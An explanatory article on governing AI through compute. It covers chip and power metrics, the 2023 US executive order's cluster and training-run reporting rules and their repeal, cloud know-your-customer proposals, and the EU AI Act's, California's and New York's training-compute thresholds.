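# Proposals to disclose large AI computing infrastructure and to set international standards for compute

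## What compute is, how it is measured and why governments want to track it

Compute means the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and also the chips that supply it. The most advanced systems need hundreds of thousands of specialized chips in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. Since 2023, legislators, regulators and researchers have written many rules and proposals that would require the owners, financiers or users of this infrastructure to report it. Under some international proposals, governments would agree on how to measure compute, declare what they have and let others check.

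### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic of neural networks in parallel. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The usual reference chip is the H100, which the US company Nvidia began selling in 2022. H100s typically sit eight to a server, next to ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Operators link thousands of servers into a cluster so that all the chips can work on one job. A data center is the building or campus that supplies the clusters with power and cooling.

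Sources differ on what counts as a single computing facility, and any reporting duty has to settle on a definition. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which sets out the general case for governing AI through its hardware, uses "cluster" for any compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) counts only machines that are on one contiguous campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates of AI hardware, groups buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. A company with two linked halls 15 km apart could have one cluster by the first definition and two sites by the others, which could determine whether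 it falls above or below a legal threshold.

AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by running through a large body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model when somebody uses it. A single training run takes far more compute than any one user's inference, but Sastry and colleagues note that inference summed over all users generally uses many times more compute than training. Because the same chips can often do both, a regulator with a complete list of chips could work out what an owner is able to train, but would still not know which models the owner had trained.

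### Units and conversions

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOP measures the size of a computing job, such as a training run, so a threshold in FLOP applies to a model. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster, so a threshold in FLOP/s applies to a machine.

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number, since shorter numbers take less work. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures assume "sparsity", a feature that speeds up the arithmetic when a fixed share of the weights are zero. The University of Tübingen notes in its table of the chip's specifications that the values halve without sparsity. The speed is then 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 10^15, and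 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Pilz and colleagues use these lower figures, so an owner who copied the datasheet into a declaration would report twice as much compute as they would count for the same machine. A standard therefore has to specify the precision and the treatment of sparsity before anyone can add up the declarations.

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls, removes part of this ambiguity. It is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 whether calculated from its 16-bit speed (989 × 16) or its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, also uses TPP to measure whole shipments. Applicants for a license to export AI chips must state the total aggregated TPP of each item, according to the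 export rules as reproduced by CustomsMobile. A shipment of 1,000 H100s has a total TPP of about 15.8 million.

Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI converts each chip by dividing its maximum 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so a chip four times as fast counts as four H100s. This makes it easy to add up different kinds of chips, but the total leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both affect how well a cluster trains a large model.

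Chip counts can also be converted into electrical power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the processors, switches and storage around it, which gives about 1.27 kilowatts per chip. Sastry and colleagues use 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight chips, which is about the same per chip. The total for a site also depends on its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. An efficient site with a PUE of 1.1 needs about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100. For peak conditions, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes higher PUEs of about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, which gives roughly 1.5 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

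| Measure | One H100 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 989 trillion FLOP/s (about 10^15) | Datasheet value ÷ 2 |
| Speed at 8 bits | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | Datasheet value ÷ 2 |
| TPP | About 15,800 | 989 × 16, or 1,979 × 8 |
| Power with share of server | About 1.27 kW | 700 W × 1.82 |
| Power with server and cooling | About 1.4 kW | 1.27 kW × PUE of 1.1 |

Training time follows from these numbers:

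time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. The cluster's peak is 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% utilization, the cluster delivers about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The site needs about 140 megawatts (MW) during the run. Even at its peak, the same cluster can do no more than about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits in 90 days, so a count of chips can help check a developer's claim about training.

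The conversions match the reported figures for a real machine reasonably well. Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and chips of similar speed. The arithmetic above gives it 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s and 280 MW, while Pilz and colleagues report the same speed and about 300 MW.

### Site sizes and spending in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that in November 2026, among the largest AI computing sites, the New Carlisle campus had about 1,037 MW of IT power, which is the capacity for computing hardware alone. Amazon owns the campus and the AI developer Anthropic uses it. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had about 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, had about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. With a PUE of 1.2, meaning that the whole site draws 1.2 times its IT power, New Carlisle could need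 over 1,200 MW in total. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity, about 2,263 MW in 2028. These site figures are outside estimates, and Epoch AI reports that such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

Data centers rank differently by computing capacity than by power. Epoch AI's projections from mid-2026 put Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, Abilene at 1.0 million by November and New Carlisle, which has the most power of the three, at 820,000 in June. The different dates may explain part of the change in ranking, but chips also differ in how much arithmetic they do per watt. The 946 MW at Colossus 2 would run only about 740,000 actual H100s. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt in leading systems improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, the owner of a site just below a fixed threshold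 in megawatts could add about a third more compute each year without having to report it.

Over time, more and more machines reach any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The training run that took 29 days in the example would take about three days on a million H100-equivalents if one developer could use the whole site, which is not always the case. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated trends from 2019 to 2025 and projected that the leading machine in 2030 would have two million chips, require 9 gigawatts of power and contain $200 billion of hardware. They consider power the most likely obstacle.

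*Largest AI Data Center* estimates that 20.2 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide through 2025. Epoch AI calculates that running every AI chip sold by then would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and their combined guidance for the full year at $720–740 billion. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Capital spending is a loose measure of AI compute because it also covers things like Amazon's warehouses. Still, most of the third-quarter money went into chips and data centers, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's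 *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. SpaceX, which is not one of these four companies, plans to spend $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027.

### Four properties of compute

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the input governments can most readily act on, and they rest the argument on four properties. (Whether a count of training compute is a good proxy for risk is a separate and more contested matter.)

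Compute is detectable because a large AI data center covers up to several football fields, costs billions of dollars, and needs permits and an allocation of power. Governments can use the traces these leave to find sites and check what their owners declare. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that detection has limits. An owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant. Most large data centers also hold general-purpose machines, and satellite images cannot show which models the chips are running. Spreading training over many smaller sites would make detection even harder.

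Compute is excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Once data and algorithms are published, however, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips have to be physically moved across borders, and a cloud provider can end a customer's access to them by closing the account. Export licenses for chips can therefore work, and a government can order a provider to cut off a user who has broken the rules.

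Compute is also quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and can be counted. A government can therefore set a legal threshold that exempts small users, which would be hard to do for a research team's talent. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified." The claim is reasonable for measurement and reporting once the definitions are fixed, but less so for verification. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

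Finally, a few firms dominate the supply chain. At the time of the 2024 paper, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC needs. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center graphics processors, excluding the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A government can therefore place a duty on a handful of companies instead of thousands, for instance by requiring producers and resellers to record each transfer of chips in a registry. Secret production would be hard because advanced chip factories are so difficult to build. Ansari warns that this advantage may not last. Meters built into the chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and manufacturing could be less concentrated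 by then.

Sastry and colleagues list three things these properties let a government do: see who is developing AI, influence who gets the means to develop it, and enforce rules. Disclosure serves the first purpose, but the other two also rely on it, since an authority cannot penalize a training run it does not know about.

### What to disclose, to whom and for what purpose

Disclosure rules for compute can require different levels of detail. They can cover finances, such as capital spending, leases and debts, or the facility's location, power and water. They can also cover the type and number of chips inside, which customers rent them and who owns those customers. The most detailed rules would cover the workloads customers run. Different parties hold this information. A utility knows how much power a site draws but usually not which chips draw it. Oracle knows what it has installed at Abilene,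 and OpenAI knows what it trains there. A cloud provider has billing records of chip-hours and can often tell training from inference by the network traffic, because inference needs a constant exchange with users.

Most existing rules cover only one or two of these levels. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a broader global registry, where owners of large clusters would report each cluster's location, capacity and changes of possession, as well as who they give access to and the type of use. Even this proposal leaves out finances, presumably because the registry has a different purpose from a stock-exchange filing.

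The design of a disclosure rule depends mostly on its purpose. For safety, an authority wants to know who is training the most capable models so that it can apply the precautions the law requires. For national security, the aim is partly to keep an advantage. In its chip rule of January 2025, BIS cites a statute under which security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. An official with that aim cares about the chips and who ultimately controls them. Grid and water planners need to know the peak demand at a given place and the date it will arrive, and the tenant's name is of little use to them. Investors want to know what the companies owe. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes record borrowing, sales of shares and trillions of dollars in future obligations, and LaC News24's *Big tech,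 utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts the investment-grade bonds of five of the companies at $218 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

Disclosure is also meant to prevent unfounded alarm between rival states. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength, the "missile gap", created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Sastry and colleagues see the same danger in large compute investments that outsiders cannot interpret, though they add that more openness could speed up a race in certain cases. They also worry that a regulator with records of every large cluster's location, ownership and use would be an attractive target for spies, and that an employee who left for a competitor could take much of that information along. Who receives the information, whether the public, a domestic regulator or a foreign inspector, therefore matters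 about as much as what is reported.

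## The US reporting order of 2023 and its repeal

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports on the largest AI training runs and on the clusters capable of them. The order was in effect for a little under 15 months. An executive order can bind private companies only as far as an existing statute allows. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 for reports from US developers and cluster owners, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies.

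### Reports on models and clusters

The model reports concerned "dual-use foundation models". *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that pose a serious security risk or could easily be modified to pose one. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. Anyone who was developing such a model, or showed an intent to develop one, had to describe current and planned training and how they protected it against attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find dangerous behavior.

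The cluster reports were much shorter. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order did not require reporting of the cluster's customers, electricity use or financing.

The order directed Commerce to define the thresholds and set interim ones until it did. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster was covered if its machines sat in a single data center, had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and communicated over links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition distinguishes machines that can share one training job from loosely connected servers.

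The order's cluster threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s is about the speed of the 100,000 H100s in the earlier training example, so it covered machines that could produce a reportable model in about a month. But the order did not specify the precision at which to measure speed. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and 50,500 at 8 bits, or about 25,000 using Nvidia's 8-bit figure with sparsity. It also applied only to clusters at a single site, so an owner could have linked two clusters of 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in separate data centers without reporting either, although a developer who used both for a training run above 10^26 operations would still have had to report the run.

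### The proposal for quarterly reports

Commerce started with a mandatory survey. BIS sent it on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent system, with some changes to the thresholds:

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
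| Training run | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Run on mainly biological sequences | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, without sparsity |
| Network links | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Site | Single data center | No condition |
| Timing | Ongoing | Every quarter |

The faster networking figure would have exempted some clusters. Without the site condition, the rule would also have covered some new ones. For example, two linked halls 15 km apart could have counted as one cluster. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which removed a possible factor-of-two disagreement. It still did not specify the bit length of the operations, so the threshold could have meant either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s.

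Companies would have had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if they had a reportable run or cluster, or planned one within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. They would have had 14 days to resubmit incomplete filings and seven to answer any further questions. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop.

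The draft regulation named four topics for the questions: training activities, model weights, red-team results, and other safety or national security information. All four are mainly about models. BIS acknowledged in its explanation that the order also required reporting the location and capacity of clusters, but the list omitted both. BIS also did not plan to check the answers independently. The DPA allows sworn testimony and inspections of records and premises, but the draft section provided only for written questions.

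The duty would have covered US citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

Developers can rent chips without owning a cluster, so the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to the companies that rent them out. Its January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, covered infrastructure as a service, in which customers rent processing power, storage or networks and run their own software on them. The proposal combined Biden's order with Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which addressed hackers who rent American servers, carry out an attack and move on before investigators can identify them.

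Under the proposal, each provider would have:

1. collected every customer's name, address, payment source, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses;
2. collected the same details for each beneficial owner, meaning a person with substantial control of the customer or at least 25% of it;
3. verified the identity of the foreign customers and foreign owners;
4. kept the records for two years after the account closed or was last used;
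5. certified its program to Commerce every year and stated how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

Foreign resellers would have needed equivalent programs. A provider with evidence that a reseller was not running one would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

The AI provision added a requirement that providers report whenever a foreign customer trained a large model that could aid malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order counted a model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. The report would have contained the customer's details and the existence of the training run. The proposal's definition of "knowledge" included deliberate avoidance of the facts, so providers could not escape the duty that way. Providers that failed to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

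The scheme had two large exclusions. Providers did not have to verify the identity of customers they had determined were American, and the rule did not apply to foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies. A foreign developer could have rented computing power from such a subsidiary without triggering either the identity check or the training report.

Several commenters on a 2021 draft had warned that skilled attackers would get around identity checks and that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the goal but expected the measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology backed customer identification but advised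 BIS to hold off on the AI-training reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. That distinction is sensible because customer records can help investigators trace an attack even if some customers leave, whereas a count of foreign training runs loses much of its value if the largest ones move abroad.

### A broader role for cloud providers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for compute in 2023, an idea borrowed from banking. Their scheme is narrower than the Commerce proposal in that it concentrates on customers who use very large amounts of compute. As Ansari describes it, the provider first establishes who the customer is, who owns it, who its key personnel are and what it wants the compute for. The provider then adds up the customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of the regulatory threshold, without needing to read the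 customer's data or code.

An H100 running at its 16-bit peak performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold takes at least 28 million chip-hours, or 70 million at 40% utilization. A provider that does not know the utilization could assume the peak and set its first warning at half the threshold, or 14 million chip-hours. A customer with 100,000 H100s would reach that in about six days, well before finishing the run. But each provider sees only its own chips, so if a customer divided the work equally among four providers, each would see a quarter of the total, and somebody would have to combine their records to detect the full run.

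Egan and Heim were also among the contributors to a more general plan. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare compute providers to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. They give providers four roles:

- **Securing:** protecting model weights, training data and the computing infrastructure from theft and attack.
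- **Record keeping:** storing high-level data on who used how much compute, which can help the authorities trace the source of an incident.
- **Verifying:** checking customers' identities and some of their claims, for instance whether they have reported a training run above the threshold.
- **Enforcing:** limiting or cutting off compute for customers who break the rules.

Reporting to the government is a separate duty, to be set by law. They thought Executive Order 14110 had begun to require record keeping, but only for foreign customers, and they wanted to extend it to American customers who use compute on a frontier scale. They also wanted to cover AI companies that own their data centers, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. This case is difficult because the company would be keeping records on itself.

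### What providers can see without reading customer data

Providers already know which chips a customer has rented, for how long and how the chips are networked. They can also measure power draw and network traffic. Heim and colleagues conclude that this information is probably enough to work out what type of job is running and how much compute it has used. It does not show which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Checking either would require access to code and data, or new "confidential computing" services that let customers prove specific facts without revealing the rest.

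The best result for recognizing workloads comes from classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of records from a computing cluster. Ansari reports that they identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power consumption, network bandwidth and the activity of chip cores and memory. But nobody has systematically tested them against customers who deliberately disguise training, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

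Even without any evasion, a classifier with 95% accuracy can flag more false positives than training runs, because large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs, of which ten are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 others. Counting chip-hours first would help a great deal, because the provider would then need to classify only the few customers whose usage is near the threshold. The chip-hour count is therefore probably more useful than the classifier for finding reportable runs, while the classifier can help distinguish a large training run from an equally large inference service.

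### The dispute over legal authority

AI legislation had stalled in Congress, Shepardson reported in *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers* (Reuters, September 2024). The domestic reports therefore depended on whether the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, authorized the government to require them.

BIS argued that the DPA authorized the reporting requirement. The act lets the president collect information to study whether US industry can support national defense, which it defines to include homeland security and energy production. Makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already use AI, and BIS expected them to need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. In its view, the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build such models and whether the models were reliable and secure, and to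 prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use them.

The opposing argument is that the DPA exists to secure supplies, while the order used it to supervise the safety of a commercial product. Almost any general-purpose technology is useful to the military, so BIS's reasoning has no obvious limit. Industry studies also normally end, whereas the quarterly duty would have continued as long as a company kept training large models. The government could reply that the statute lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". BIS already surveyed other industries under the act about their supply chains, finances and research. The government also did not claim any power to stop a training run in the order's reporting section.

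The government's case seems stronger for clusters than for models. A list of large clusters and their capacity is close to an ordinary survey of industrial capacity, while requiring tests of whether a model helps terrorists make weapons looks more like safety regulation. The order ended before any court ruled on the question.

IEEPA requires a declared national emergency, and the order relied on one declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The cloud proposal therefore covered only foreign customers and described the models in terms of malicious cyber activity, even though the interim test was only an amount of compute. Extending the checks to American customers, as Heim and colleagues wanted, would have required another legal basis.

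### Objections on cost and confidentiality

BIS estimated that the quarterly reports would impose a total burden of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, which is trivial for the owner of a cluster above the threshold.

The cloud proposal could have reached many more firms. Commerce estimated the number at between 25 and 1,837. The upper figure includes every US telecommunications reseller, and Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably do not resell cloud services. It estimated that a manager would need about two weeks to develop an identification program. Most commenters on the 2021 draft had expected substantial costs. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded by letting providers design their own checks and letting resellers adopt a larger provider's program. It also offered exemptions for companies with good security practices and dropped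 the idea of collecting national identification numbers.

Commenters had also asked how the identity checks would fit with European and Californian privacy law. Commerce answered that those laws either did not protect the information or allowed exceptions for it. The DPA forbids publishing the domestic reports unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. That protects companies from official disclosure but does little to stop spies from stealing a central record of every large cluster, a danger that Sastry and colleagues raised. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it.

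### Revocation and what remains

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, removing the instruction behind the proposal for quarterly reports. The proposal had not taken effect by November 2024, when AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, collected the text for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, collected in March 2025, still describes the cloud rule as a proposal.

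Commerce had received initial survey responses from major AI developers and compute providers by September 2024, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. BIS's notice does not include the number of responses or their contents, so outsiders cannot tell how many clusters the companies declared or whether the declarations were complete. Ansari concludes that the order proved that compute reporting was administratively workable and that reporting by cloud providers was operationally feasible. The survey partly supports the first claim, because BIS was able to question a small group of known companies. The second claim is too strong, because the order only told Commerce to propose rules for cloud providers, and those rules were still a proposal when the order ended.

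Some of the legal foundations predate the order. Executive Order 13984, the basis for identifying foreign cloud customers, is separate and was not repealed with Biden's order. BIS's power to survey industry came from the DPA and a 2012 executive order, so by BIS's own interpretation it could send another survey as long as Congress keeps the DPA in force. States have since written the 10^26 threshold into law, and BIS included customer checks in a 2026 export rule.

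## Laws that require developers to count training compute

When Trump revoked Biden's order, the United States lost its only federal program for collecting reports on large training runs. The European Union, California and New York now have laws that also measure training compute. Under each law, a developer counts the operations used to train a model and takes on further duties if the total exceeds a set threshold. These laws apply to models, so a company that owns a large cluster but trains nothing on it has no training compute to count.

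### The two European thresholds

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A provider is a company or other body, based anywhere, that develops a model or has one developed and offers it in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's interpretation of these rules. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

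The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, the lower threshold, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather falls outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is low by current standards, since the cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass it in about 42 minutes.

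The same cluster would reach the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, in about three days. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

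The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Since developers allocate compute before a large run begins, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run and notify it then if the estimate reaches the threshold. The notification gives the amount of compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the provider estimated it. The guidelines do not require providers to report where the chips are, although Biden's order required cluster owners to do so.

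Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation must include the compute used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Act does not require providers to publish these figures. Providers of free, open-source models can be exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model has systemic risk.

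A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and safety measures are not grounds for exemption. As the most advanced models improve, the argument becomes easier to make for a model of a given size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

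### Counting by chip-hours and by architecture

The guidelines describe two ways to count. The hardware-based method rearranges the earlier formula for training time, with N chips, L seconds of use, a peak speed of H per chip and an average utilization of U:

C = N × L × H × U

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds, to train. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed 50% utilization, training used about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10^23.

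The architecture-based method needs no information about hardware. For many large language models, the count is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterward. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This model has almost four times as many parameters as the first but took about a ninth of the compute, because its developer trained it on far less data per parameter.

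Both methods also work for models above the upper threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. With 405 billion parameters, that implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The same amount of compute would take about 21 million H100-hours at 50% utilization. A cloud provider would know the chip-hours, while perhaps only the developer would know the token and parameter counts. A regulator that asked for both calculations could easily check one against the other. But the guidelines let developers choose one method, so a developer that counts by architecture can comply without revealing anything about its hardware.

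The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their bit length. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can halve the training time but leaves the count unchanged. Total processing performance, the measure used in export controls, would count an 8-bit operation half as much as a 16-bit one.

Providers must estimate compute to within 30%, in their best judgment, and document their assumptions. A provider that sends no notification because it estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, would be within that margin even if the true total were 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

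For the upper threshold, providers add up nearly everything that contributes to the model's capabilities:

| Counts toward the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Training a "parent" model for distillation |
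| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another, called the parent. The developer counts the compute the parent uses to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the parent.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company neither knows nor can estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that passes the limit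 with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the same risk duties as the original provider, though its technical documentation only has to cover the modification.

The Commission chose a relative rule because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. A third of the estimate for Llama 3 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it and stay below the limit. This is an odd result for models of this size, because a new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to have systemic risk. A company that did not know how much compute the original model took to train would reach its limit at about a quarter of that amount. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

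### European enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalize providers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can fine providers for failing to notify, among other breaches.

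*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times). The whistleblower channel may be particularly useful for checking declared compute, because testing a finished model gives only weak evidence of how many operations went into training it, while an employee who worked on the training run could know that a declared total was false.

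Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a Commission official who promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Meta has not signed, but the Act still applies to it. Enforcement is also politically risky. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, which would also suit an office of this size.

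### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the number in Biden's order. SB 53 calls a model above this threshold a "frontier model" and includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. Unlike the European guidelines, it does not specify details such as how to treat synthetic data or how large an error is acceptable. Most duties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

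| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Compute figure | Provider notifies the Commission | Only determines who is covered | Only determines who is covered |
| Incident reports | To the Commission | To the state, normally within 15 days | To the state, within 72 hours |
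| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In effect | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

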